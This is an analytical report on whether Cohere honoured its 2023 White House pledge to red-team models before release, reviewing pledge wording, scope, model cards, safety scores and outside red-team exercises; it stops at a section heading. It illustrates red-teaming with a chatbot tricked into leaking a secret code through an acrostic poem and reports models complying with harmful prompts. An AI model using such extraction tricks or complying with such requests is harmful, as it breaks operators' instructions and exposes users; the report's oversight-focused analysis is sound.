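# Whether Cohere kept its pledge to red-team models before release

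## What Cohere promised in September 2023

Cohere is a Canadian company that builds large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and sells them mainly to businesses and governments. In September 2023 it joined a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, the first of which was to red-team its models.

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find harmful or unsafe behaviour, so that the developer can fix or report it. Suppose a bakery puts a chatbot on its website and tells it never to reveal the staff discount code. A red-teamer asks for the code, and the chatbot refuses. The red-teamer then asks for a poem about bread in which the first letters of the lines spell out the code, and the chatbot writes it. The bakery can now fix the weakness and have someone test the chatbot again.

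Red-teaming is internal when the bakery's own staff do it and external when independent people or organisations do it. It differs from a penetration test, in which someone tries to break into the bakery's servers. That test shows the owner how secure the software is, but not what the chatbot will write. Red-teaming also differs from a safety benchmark, in which testers give every model the same fixed set of prompts and apply the same scoring rule. A benchmark makes models comparable, but testers don't think up new approaches, such as the bread poem, as they go.

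### Two rounds of signatures

The Biden administration collected the commitments in three rounds. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists seven companies in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House announced the second group on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. It presented the commitments as a bridge to government action, and was already preparing an executive order on AI.

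Gomez discussed the pledge with Axios soon after the signing, but the published interview did not mention red-teaming. "I think this time we are early," he said, meaning that the commitments had come before wide deployment of the technology. He talked most about data privacy, the chief worry of business customers, who fear that a model will absorb confidential material and leak it. Asked about doomsday scenarios, he acknowledged that what bad actors could do with open-source models was "very real", but he called much of the talk a distraction from more likely harms such as misinformation and large-scale phishing. "It's not new risk, it's very amplified existing risk," he said.

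Cohere took the same position the following month in a written submission to the US Senate, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). It called stoking existential fear a distraction, perhaps one convenient for incumbents. It also cited the pledge as a credential, saying it was the only developer of large language models to have signed both the White House commitments and Canada's voluntary code on generative AI.

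### What the first commitment requires

Cohere joined the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which contains eight commitments. Under the first, companies promise internal and external red-teaming, and a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for "all major public releases of new models within scope". They also promise to draw on independent domain experts, who know a dangerous field well enough to judge whether a model's answer would help someone do harm, which a general tester often cannot.

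In designing the regime, companies must give "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model that makes it easier to design or acquire a weapon (the usual abbreviation, CBRN, adds nuclear weapons, which this list leaves out);
- cyber capabilities, such as finding or exploiting weaknesses in software, with the proviso that the same skills can serve defence;
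- the effects of tool use and of interaction with other systems, including the capacity to control physical ones;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself, or "self-replicate";
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The pledge covers the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The commitments signed by other companies in July had no such qualifier. It is especially useful to a company that shares Gomez's view of which risks matter, because Cohere could argue that a model for searching company files has no bearing on chemical weapons.

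The argument has limits, because a developer has to test a model to learn whether it has a dangerous capability. The qualifier can therefore justify a light test more easily than no test. Some of the areas are also plainly relevant to what Cohere sells. Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) describes the model as trained to excel at coding and tool use, among other business tasks, which makes at least the second and third areas relevant. The appeal to "use case" is weaker still for Command A+, because Cohere also published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) under an open licence, and anyone who downloads them can choose their own use.

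The signed text ties red-teaming to releases without stating that it must come first, but pre-release testing is the natural reading. In the White House announcement, companies explicitly commit to testing their systems "before their release", partly through independent experts. The sixth commitment also refers to adversarial testing that evaluates a model's "fitness for deployment", which a developer can hardly do after deployment. Penetration tests don't count as red-teaming, even though the announcement uses the phrase "security testing" in its place, because nearly all of the list of five areas concerns what a model can do rather than who can break into it.

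The first commitment also requires companies to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures publicly, in what the text calls transparency reports. The sixth requires them to publish such a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report should include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The one exception is evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which companies need to publish only as far as is responsible. Wang and colleagues remark that companies promised public information only under the sixth commitment. This slightly understates what companies promised, because the first commitment also requires public disclosure, although both disclosures go in the same report.

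The text sets no standard for how much testing is enough, such as a number of testers or hours, and it does not define "major". Two researchers on Wang's team independently judged 16 companies against all eight commitments. They agreed on about three-quarters of their first verdicts, and the team named the ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement.

### Which models the pledge covers

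The July and September rounds differ most in which models they cover. The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. For each signatory, the September text instead covers models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company".

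The July wording would probably have required nothing of Cohere for most of its releases. No Cohere model appears among the examples, and the company has never built its business on having the most powerful model in the world. At the launch of Command A in March 2025, co-founder Nick Frosst said, "We've never believed in things like AGI or the bigger is better mentality", as quoted in BetaKit's *Cohere says Command A model edges out LLM competition in speed*. The journalists Hemmadi and Look reported that Cohere claimed Command A matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, which falls short of claiming to surpass them.

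The exemption is only probable because "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to the frontier as of July 2023, a model on a par with GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, had arguably passed that frontier by 2025.

The September wording has no such loophole. It covers any model more powerful than the company's previous best, so any improvement on that model is covered by definition. Cohere (2026) said at launch that Command A+ "surpasses every previous generation in the Command series", which nearly restates the scope clause.

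The word "current" is ambiguous in the September text too, and the ambiguity has larger consequences for Cohere. If it refers to the date of signing, the threshold is fixed at the level of Cohere's best model on 12 September 2023. As the technology improves, more and more models exceed that threshold, until even a small, cheap model is covered because it outperforms the 2023 flagship. If "current" refers to the date of each release, the threshold rises with every new flagship, and a smaller or more specialised model that falls short of the company's best at the time is exempt.

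Both readings have some support. The July text named particular models, which suggests that the scope was fixed at signing. But the commitments were to stay in force for years, and a promise about new and more powerful models makes most sense if its scope changes as models advance. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each company on its flagship model, though they accepted that other models might also be in scope. Either reading covers a new flagship, so the dispute is over lesser releases, such as small models and some releases from Cohere Labs, the company's research arm.

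The pledge also does not define "overall more powerful," so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a model that is better than its predecessor at translation but worse at coding.

### How long it lasts, and whether a law has replaced it

Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures like this pledge carry no penalties for companies that break them, and that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or inform the public about it. The commitments have no end date, but companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. A later administration rescinded the executive order that the White House was preparing in September 2023, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments were not undone.

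The European Union's AI Act is the law that comes closest to replacing these promises for Cohere. Its duties for general-purpose models, which include large language models, applied from 2 August 2025. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. The duties apply to Cohere, whose training-data summary for Command A+, dated 31 July 2026, is a document the Act requires.

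However, the Act requires anything like red-teaming only for the upper of its two tiers, models with "systemic risk". Article 55, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, obliges developers to conduct and document adversarial testing of these models. Under Article 51, as the European Commission publishes it, a model is presumed to belong to that tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also place a model there by decision.

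A rough calculation suggests that Command A+ falls below the line. Cohere (2026) gives its size as 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 25 billion) ≈ 67 trillion tokens

Cohere would have had to train the model on about 67 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which is possible but unlikely.

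For models in the lower tier, Article 53, also in the European Commission's edition, requires technical documentation that covers testing and the results of evaluation. Developers give it to the authorities on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement. Command A+ has such a licence, so Cohere's remaining duties for it are probably a copyright policy and the public summary of training data. Cohere has also signed the code of practice for complying with the Act, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers with models in the upper tier.

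The better view is that the pledge still stands. A lawyer for Cohere could argue that the Act ended it, because the pledge refers to the same "issues", not the same duties, and European legislators considered adversarial testing and chose to require it only of the largest models. That reading is strained, because it would let a law that doesn't require a model to be red-teamed cancel a promise to red-team it. It would also let a European law end a promise made in Washington. Even if the reading were right, the pledge would still have covered the models Cohere released in the two years between signing it and August 2025.

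### Five questions for the evidence

The commitment has several parts, and a company can keep one and neglect another, so each model in scope has to be checked on five points.

1. **Was there internal testing?** Cohere's own staff must have attacked the model. A score on a safety benchmark is evidence of some safety work, but not of this.
2. **Was there external testing?** Independent people or organisations must have attacked it too. An outside firm's penetration test of Cohere's servers does not count.
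3. **Did the testing precede release?** Outsiders who probe a model that customers already use may do valuable work, but it is not pre-release testing.
4. **Did it cover the listed risks?** A thorough study of bias leaves cyber capabilities untouched, and the qualifier about relevance excuses only some gaps.
5. **Did Cohere disclose it?** The usual place would be a model card, a developer's public summary of a model's uses, limits and test results. If Cohere published no procedures or results for a model in scope, it fell short on disclosure, but the other four questions stay open, because a company can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing.

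## What Cohere published about the safety of each model

Since signing the pledge, Cohere has released four flagship models (Command R, Command R+, Command A and Command A+), along with updates, smaller models and specialised ones. The table shows which of them the pledge covers if "current" refers to Cohere's best model of September 2023, and which it covers if the threshold rises with each new flagship. Most of the dates come from Cohere's list of models, where the version names include the month. Whether the pledge covers a model is inferred from how Cohere describes it.

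| Model | Release | Fixed threshold | Rising threshold | Safety information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | March 2024 | In scope | In scope | Model card, updated October 2024 |
| Command R+ | April 2024 | In scope | In scope | Same model card |
| Updated Command R and R+ | August 2024 | In scope | R+ probably in, R probably out | Same model card |
| Aya family | Aya, Aya 23 and Aya Expanse 2024; Aya Vision 2025; Tiny Aya February 2026 | Unclear | Probably out | Research papers |
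| Command R7B | December 2024 | Unclear | Out | Scores in the Command A report |
| Command A | March 2025 | In scope | In scope | Technical report |
| Command A Vision | July 2025 | Probably in | Unclear | Notes on safety settings |
| Command A Reasoning | August 2025 | Probably in | Probably in | Warning about safety settings |
| Command A Translate | August 2025 | Unclear | Probably out | Not established |
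| Command A+ | May 2026 | In scope | In scope | No test results in four launch documents |
| North Mini Code | June 2026 | Unclear | Probably out | No test results in release notes |
| North Small Translate | Second half of 2026 | Unclear | Probably out | No test results in release notes |

The table leaves out Cohere's search, document-parsing and transcription models, which do narrower jobs and are hard to call "overall more powerful" than a Command model. It also leaves out updates to the original Command model, which Cohere lists without dates.

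Cohere's own claims put its flagship models within the pledge's scope, whether the threshold is fixed or rises as Cohere releases better models. Cohere describes Command R and Command R+ as working at "a higher quality, more reliably" than previous models, and *Announcing Command A* calls Command A the company's "most performant model to date". The technical report *Command A* (2025) gives Command R7B a pass rate of 71.9% on 22 business tasks, compared with 87.4% for the version of Command R+ already on sale. The pledge therefore doesn't cover Command R7B if the threshold rises, but if the threshold is fixed, the answer depends on how Command R7B compares with the 2023 Command model.

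The Aya models may fall outside the pledge for the same reason. Cohere Labs builds them to bring AI to more languages, not to be Cohere's most powerful models. The largest Aya models on Cohere's current list have 32 billion parameters, while Command R+ has 104 billion. Tiny Aya has 3.35 billion, and *Cohere launches a family of open multilingual models* (Mehta, 2026) reports that it can run on a laptop. Size is only a rough guide to power. An Aya model may well beat a Command model in a language the latter barely covers, but that probably doesn't make it more powerful overall.

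Cohere Labs collected red-teaming prompts in several languages for a 2024 research paper, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. The paper shows that the company's researchers know how to attack a model, but not that anyone attacked a particular model before its release or that a bad result could have delayed a release.

### A bias benchmark for Command R and Command R+

Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* (2024) is the main safety document for these two models. Its test results come from BOLD (Biases in Open-ended Language Generation), a dataset that Dhamala and colleagues published in 2021. BOLD consists of nearly 24,000 sentence openings about profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. The model completes each sentence, and software scores the completions for toxicity, positive or negative sentiment, and "regard", meaning how favourably the text portrays a group.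 If completions about women are more negative than those about men, the model has a gender bias.

Cohere reports that both models show "a lack of bias" and that their output is "very rarely toxic". The two differed somewhat on gender and religion, and Command R+, the more powerful one, tended to be slightly less biased.

These results bear on bias and discrimination, one of the pledge's five risk areas, but BOLD is not red-teaming because its prompts are ordinary sentence openings, not attempts to make the model misbehave. Running it on the bakery's chatbot would show whether the chatbot writes about all customers with equal respect, but not whether it would reveal the discount code.

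Cohere writes that its safeguards against harmful text "are effective" and refers readers to the BOLD results in its benchmark section for support. But a model with no safeguards against misuse can pass BOLD if it writes politely when unprovoked. Cohere also warns on the same card that toxic output is more likely in long conversations, which BOLD doesn't test because its prompts are single sentence openings.

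The card also has a section on misuse, which lists fake grassroots campaigns, misinformation and automated decisions about people as dangers. Cohere says it wants to help customers stop "adversarial actors". The card does not report any test in which someone played the part of such an actor, and it does not mention red-teaming.

Cohere last updated the card on 31 October 2024, about seven months after Command R came out and two months after the August updates. The card therefore doesn't show when Cohere ran the tests or what customers could read when either model was new. Cohere also doesn't say whether the results are for the spring or the August versions.

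Cohere Labs published a second card for Command R+ on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but it adds little about safety. Its evaluation section compares the model with rivals on six general tests. The closest to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Command R+ scored 56.3, ahead of Llama 2 70B Chat at 52.8 and behind DBRX Instruct at 66.9. The card also includes a safety instruction for the model, "Don't answer questions that are harmful or immoral", but no results on how well the model obeys it.

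### Command A and its safety scores

Cohere disclosed far more about Command A. The model's Cohere Labs card on Hugging Face has no safety scores, but it links to the technical report, which lists five kinds of content the model should not produce: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and sexual content. Cohere says it chose these to focus on "practical safety considerations, driven both by model capabilities and deployment use cases". This focus is close to the pledge's qualifier about relevance and fits Gomez's view that familiar harms matter more than doomsday scenarios.

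For the main test, Cohere gave each model prompts that might draw out unsafe content in the five categories, and a language model judged whether each answer was safe. To check its judgments, Cohere's safety specialists also labelled answers, with three labels per item. Cohere ran the models without a system prompt (the standing instructions a business normally adds) because someone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

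The scores below are percentages of safe answers.

| Model | Overall | Misinformation | Self-harm | Child sexual exploitation | Sexual content | Violence and hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 76.9 | 90.4 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.4 | 61.5 | 60.3 | 86.3 | 91.6 | 90.0 |
| Command A | 70.4 | 67.9 | 61.2 | 87.5 | 63.1 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 76.9 | 69.9 | 33.7 | 95.5 | 84.4 |
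| Command R7B | 58.2 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 67.0 | 47.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 37.0 | 74.1 | 34.8 | 74.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 45.7 | 57.7 | 37.0 | 74.8 | 8.0 | 71.0 |
| Command R (August 2024) | 31.3 | 38.5 | 26.0 | 37.8 | 3.9 | 50.4 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 30.2 | 42.3 | 21.9 | 45.9 | 5.1 | 47.3 |

Command A came third among the large models. Cohere describes it as "closely following" Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen, which is fair for Qwen, but Claude scored almost ten points higher. Cohere defines the overall score as the plain average of the five category scores, yet Command A's category scores average 73.9, not the reported 70.4, and the other large models show similar gaps. Recalculating the averages does not change the ranking of the large models.

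Cohere had described Command R and Command R+ as very rarely toxic based on their BOLD results, but when it used prompts that invited harm, the August 2024 versions answered safely less than a third of the time. Sexual content lowers those scores, and some customers may not mind it, but both models still average below 40% without that category. The two findings are compatible because a model can complete harmless sentences without toxic language and still comply with harmful requests.

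Command A did much better by the same measure, but Cohere reported that it still gave unsafe answers to about one in eight prompts on child sexual exploitation and almost four in ten on self-harm.

Cohere also ran a head-to-head test on the same prompts, in which a panel of language models picked the safer of two answers. Command A beat every large rival, including Claude, which won only 26.4% of its comparisons. This is because the panel broke ties between safe answers by choosing the better-written or more helpful one, so the results reflect helpfulness as well as safety. The panel agreed with human judges 77.7% of the time, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

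A model could score well on safety by refusing everything, so Cohere also measured how often models refused harmless requests. A question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program is an example of such a request. On XSTest, a public benchmark, Command A wrongly refused 1.1% of prompts and Claude 3.6%. On Cohere's harder internal set, however, Command A wrongly refused 7.1% and Claude 4.1%.

The safety sections of *Command A* mention red-teaming only in connection with these refusals. Cohere built its internal refusal set by red-teaming the August 2024 version of Command R+, and collected prompts in other languages by red-teaming with its multilingual annotators. This is good evidence that Cohere staff red-teamed a Command model by early 2025. However, Cohere says the purpose was to find harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, which is nearly the opposite of what it pledged to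 look for. Cohere also doesn't say whether it red-teamed Command R+ before or after releasing it.

According to the safety sections, "specialist external vendors" helped label training data. Labelling answers as safe or unsafe is not external red-teaming, and Cohere doesn't present it as such. The main safety test isn't red-teaming either, because it runs a fixed set of prompts through each model and nobody adapts them to the replies. It is closer to red-teaming than BOLD is, because its prompts invite harmful answers.

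Cohere tested most carefully for bias. It asked models to summarise how well a résumé suited a job, then changed the candidate's apparent race or gender and checked whether the summary changed in tone, readability or regard. It repeated each request five times because a model's answers vary. Command A showed no measurable effect of gender and failed about 1% of the race checks, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2. Command R7B failed about 4%. Cohere cautions that most unfairness in automated hiring arises earlier, when software selects which résumés to show.

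For the later variants of Command A, Cohere's *Safety Modes* documentation describes settings but gives no test results. In "strict" mode a model avoids sensitive topics altogether, and in the default "contextual" mode it may discuss them but should refuse to enable harm. Cohere warns that these modes are not optimised for Command A Reasoning when its reasoning is switched on, and tells customers to monitor the model closely in sensitive settings. The pledge asks companies to publish limitations of this kind, but the warning does not include how often the safeguards fail.

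### Command A+ and the North models

Command A+ is the 2026 release most clearly in scope. Cohere introduced it with four documents: a documentation page, a technical post titled *Introducing Command A+* (2026), a press release (2026), and a Cohere Labs model card on Hugging Face. None of them contains a safety test result or mentions red-teaming. The documentation page says that Cohere filters toxic or harmful material out of the training data and that the model supports safety modes.

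The Command A card links to a full technical report, but the Command A+ card refers readers to the technical post for more detail, and that post covers only capability and speed. None of the four documents links to a safety report for Command A+, though Cohere may have published one elsewhere, or tested the model and kept the results private.

The gap is more serious because Cohere reports large gains in capability. On a test of customer-service work with software tools, Command A Reasoning scored 37% and Command A+ scored 85%. On a hard test of work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 3% to 25%. Tool use and cyber capabilities are both on the pledge's list, and a model that improves this much at legitimate tasks may also improve at harmful ones. Cohere markets Command A+ for "sovereign critical infrastructure", where mistakes can have physical consequences.

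The later models are more specialised. Cohere's *Introducing North Mini Code* (2026) presents a small model for programming, and North Small Translate has the same number of parameters as Command A+ but only translates. The release notes for both, below *Open Models and Regional Serving in Model Vault*, give features and hardware requirements but no safety results. The lack of safety results matters less to the pledge here, since neither model is likely to be more powerful overall than Command A+.

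### Coverage of the listed risks

The documents cover societal risks best. BOLD and the résumé test measure bias, and the Command A report adds tests for misinformation and hate. Cohere also tested both of those categories in nine languages, using machine-translated prompts that annotators corrected.

The documents contain no results from tests related to biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The closest they come is Cohere's instruction to Command A, in strict mode, not to help with "regulated, controlled or illegal activities", but only a test could show whether the model follows it. The absence of results is weaker evidence of a failure to test here than it is for other risks, because the pledge lets companies withhold dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to publish. Cohere could still have said that it ran such tests and described how.

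For cyber capabilities, Cohere published many scores for writing and repairing code, but none for helping an attacker. It also measured how well its models complete tasks with tools, but not what happens when someone tries to use the tools to cause harm. The safety settings are also weaker for tool use, because *Safety Modes* states that a model always runs in contextual mode when a customer connects tools or documents, even if the customer has chosen strict mode. Neither the safety sections of the Command A report nor the launch documents for Command A+ mention self-replication.

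Cohere disclosed much more about safety in its 2025 technical report than in its 2024 model card. The model card reported a bias benchmark, while the technical report gave detailed scores on harmful requests, including unflattering scores. Unless a separate safety report exists, Cohere then published the least about the safety of Command A+, its most powerful and most freely available model, and fell short of the pledge's disclosure requirement for it. The open licence for Command A+ allows commercial use, whereas Cohere had released the weights of Command A for non-commercial use only.

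## What Cohere and outside testers say was done

Cohere's fullest account of how it tests its models is the *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, which Cohere (2025) published on 11 February 2025. The 19-page document sets out a general procedure but gives no test results for any named model. It is therefore evidence of what Cohere intended to do before each release, but it doesn't show what testing Cohere did before releasing Command A or Command A+. Cohere promised to update the framework, but in early December 2026 it still described it on its website as the first published version.

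Cohere published the framework partly to meet a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It was one of 16 companies that signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The signatories promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. They also promised internal and external red-teaming "for severe and novel threats", according to ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

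### The release procedure

While it trains a model, Cohere runs benchmarks, its own evaluations and "multi-disciplinary red teaming", and adjusts the training data and algorithms in response. It says it also consults domain experts. Before a major release, an outside firm runs a penetration test. As the launch approaches, Cohere's modelling organisation does a final evaluation of performance and safety. The chief executive has delegated the release decision to the chief scientist, who bases it on these final tests. Red-teaming continues after launch.

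This is Cohere's clearest statement that it red-teams models before release. Cohere writes that these exercises "may include independent external parties, such as NIST and Humane Intelligence". NIST is the US government's standards agency, and Humane Intelligence is a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI. The pledge requires external red-teaming for every major release in scope, but the framework makes it optional.

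The penetration test, by contrast, is a fixed step. It mainly targets the container, the software package in which a customer installs a model on its own machines, so it can't replace red-teaming. Cohere does write in one place that the test also checks the security of "models", but it doesn't explain how.

Outside testers matter because a company's own testers may share its blind spots. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe a common criticism of in-house red-teaming, which is that it favours the developer's categories of harm over those that users might name. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, which organises external tests, so they have an interest in the argument. But the criticism applies directly to a company that chooses which risks to look for.

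In the one example Cohere gives of its red-teaming, testers looked for cases where a model stopped following a safety instruction because someone had reworded it. The bakery might write "never reveal the discount code" or "keep the discount code secret", and the chatbot should obey either instruction. Cohere used the data to build a fixed evaluation, which it ran on later versions. This testing is closer to what Cohere pledged than the red-teaming in the Command A report, which looked for harmless requests that a model wrongly refused. However, Cohere doesn't say which model it tested, when, or how often the instructions failed.

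### A launch standard without a minimum

Cohere considers a model safe enough to launch when tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions", a standard it calls its "bright line". The rule prevents a sharp decline from one model to the next but sets no absolute level of safety.

Suppose two companies follow the rule, and each tests its models with the same 1,000 harmful requests. A careless company's last model gave 600 unsafe answers and its new one gives 595, so the company can launch it. A careful company's last model gave 20 unsafe answers and its new one gives 50. If the careful company considers that a significant regression, it has to hold back a model that is far safer than the one the careless company can launch.

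The word "significant" also allows small increases, which can add up. If the careless company ignores any increase of ten or fewer, it can release five more models, each with ten more than the last, and reach 645 unsafe answers. Comparing each new model with all its predecessors would prevent this, but it's unclear from Cohere's wording whether it does.

Under this rule, Cohere could have released Command A even if the model had safely answered only 30% of the prompts in the main safety test, as Command R+ did. Command A safely answered 70%, far more than the rule required. Customers can also run stricter tests before they use a model, and Cohere offers to help them. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reports that companies agreed in the Seoul commitments to abide by clear risk thresholds. Cohere's rule still fits poorly with that commitment, because the threshold depends on how safe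 Cohere's earlier models were.

The rule also covers only what Cohere measures. If Cohere has never tested whether its models can help someone make a weapon, it has no earlier score to compare a new model with, so the model can't fail the rule on that risk.

### The dispute over catastrophic risks

When deciding whether a model is safe enough, Cohere focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It said this more bluntly when it announced the framework, writing, "We are not focused on speculative risks."

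Cohere has held this view since at least October 2023, when it made its submission to the US Senate. In it, Cohere urged the government to fund research on "imminent" risks and to support standard methods for assessing models, including benchmarks that others could replicate. Cohere mentioned red-teaming only as a field its researchers had contributed to, and gave no results from tests of its own models.

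Some developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and treat a model that crosses one as an unacceptable risk. In its framework, Cohere argues that the research behind this approach is immature. It says studies of biological risk look at whether a model gives people access to information, but ignore the other steps between information and harm. It adds that these studies don't systematically compare models with other sources, such as the internet, so they can't show how much danger a model adds.

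These criticisms of the research are reasonable, but they are grounds for improving the tests rather than going without them. A developer could measure what a model adds by giving two groups of people the same harmless laboratory-planning task, letting both search the web, and giving only one group the model. Cohere agrees that "more work is needed" on methods, but the framework describes no test of its own for weapons or self-replication.

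The pledge lists both among the areas that need "significant attention". In the framework, Cohere mentions them mainly to explain why it concentrates on other risks. It gives more attention to the rest of the pledge's list, assessing discrimination and malware as possible harms and naming "excessive agency", the danger that a model with access to tools does more than it should.

Cohere's best reply is that the pledge includes the qualifier "where relevant" and that its customers are businesses. It rates the likelihood of someone using a model to write malware at work as low, because employers usually control what staff may do with company systems. It could make the same argument about chemical weapons.

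The reply is weaker for models that leave Cohere's control. Cohere concedes that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have "a different risk profile", and anyone can build such a chatbot from downloadable weights. Even when a business runs a model privately, Cohere has no access to the customer's data or computers. It watches for misuse only where it can see how people use the model, and otherwise relies on customers to do so. Cohere therefore needs to learn more before releasing models whose use it can't see. Even where harm is unlikely, Cohere's own method also weighs severity, and it rates the severity of malware as high to very high.

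This defence is weaker against the Seoul promise to red-team for "severe and novel threats", which has no "where relevant" clause. Cohere could answer that the promise covers only frontier models and its own are less advanced, but it introduced itself to the Senate as "a frontier foundational model developer" and put "frontier" in the framework's title.

### Two outside tests before the pledge

Lakera, a company that sells security for AI systems, reports that it red-teamed a Cohere model in July 2023 as part of a collaboration to address cybersecurity threats to language models. Lakera doesn't identify the version, so it is unclear whether Cohere had already released the model. The two companies produced a security playbook and a guide to one type of attack, but Lakera gives no test results.

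Cohere's confirmation comes from Ads Dawson, a senior security engineer at the company, who is quoted on Lakera's page. Dawson spoke of working with "companies like Lakera" and said that red-teaming exposed weak points in "our security infrastructure". That phrase could describe a penetration test, but Lakera's co-founder Mateo Rojas-Carulla described looking for imaginative ways "to break the model", which is red-teaming.

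Lakera says the same model then went to a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, in August 2023. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with models from eight developers, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt up to 21 challenges. These covered factual errors, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity, which overlap with the societal and cyber risks in the pledge.

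Cohere's part in the event is well documented. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, who became the company's head of AI safety, co-wrote the public report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). But the organisers did not label the data by developer, and while some companies supplied research models with little safety training, others supplied complete systems with extra safeguards. Readers therefore cannot tell how Cohere's model performed from the published success rates, such as the 76% for attempts to produce faulty arithmetic reported in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*.

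Cohere signed the pledge the following month. Its work with Lakera and at DEF CON shows that it was willing to let outsiders attack its models. But that work almost certainly can't count as testing under the pledge, because Command R, the first flagship the pledge covers, didn't come out until March 2024.

### NIST, Humane Intelligence and Singapore

Cohere does not say in the framework what NIST or Humane Intelligence tested. Cohere's connection with Humane Intelligence is easy to confirm, since that group helped organise the DEF CON challenge and a later one in Singapore, but NIST's role is harder to trace.

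In September and October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise open to adults living in the United States. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner give harmful advice and a travel adviser state falsehoods. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Cohere may have been one of the five, but NIST (2025) identifies the applications only by letter in its example results. NIST tests only systems that their owners submit, so Cohere would know whether it took part and could say so.

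High scorers from that exercise met at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. Kennedy and colleagues count four owners of the models or applications attacked there. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* lists four targets: Meta's Llama, the modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. These account for all four owners, so Cohere was probably not involved. The organisers never published their full report.

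The Singapore exercise, run by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024, included a Cohere model. The results are in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Experts in language and culture from nine Asian countries tested four models in person, and 308 people took part in an online round. IMDA identifies the Cohere model as Aya 23-8B, while the University of Tokyo (2024), which sent a participant, names Aya Expanse-8B. Cohere had already released both, so this was not pre-release testing. The companies had answered an open call for models, according to a news report on Magzter.

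The participants looked for cultural bias, such as an answer that assumed women were easier to cheat. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users and to avoid hacking. They invented prompts to expose harmful behaviour, so the exercise was closer to red-teaming than to a benchmark, but it didn't show how the models would withstand a determined attacker. In the in-person round, human reviewers confirmed bias in 1,335 of the 2,209 answers that participants had flagged (60%). Participants flagged only answers they thought were biased, so this percentage is not a failure rate. IMDA reports the totals for all four models combined, so Aya's results can't be separated from them.

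The exercise is good evidence that Cohere let independent experts examine a model for one of the risks the pledge covers. It does little to show that Cohere kept the pledge, because the test came after release and the Aya models probably fall outside the pledge's scope.

Cohere also writes that it cooperates with AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study advanced models, for example by submitting its "public models" for red-teaming. It names no institute or model, and a public model is one it has already released. In the United States, NIST announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Later agreements cover pre-release testing with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Reaches Deals With Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI*. Cohere is not among these five companies, but an institute elsewhere, such as in Britain or Canada, may have tested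 its models.

One outside company, Kili Technology, reports that Command R+, a flagship Cohere model, failed on 83.82% of Kili's red-teaming prompts, with similar results in English and French. Kili's page is undated and describes its own comparison of several models. The results are evidence of how Command R+ responded to attack, but not evidence that Cohere arranged external testing before releasing it.

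### Alice's tests of "model releases"

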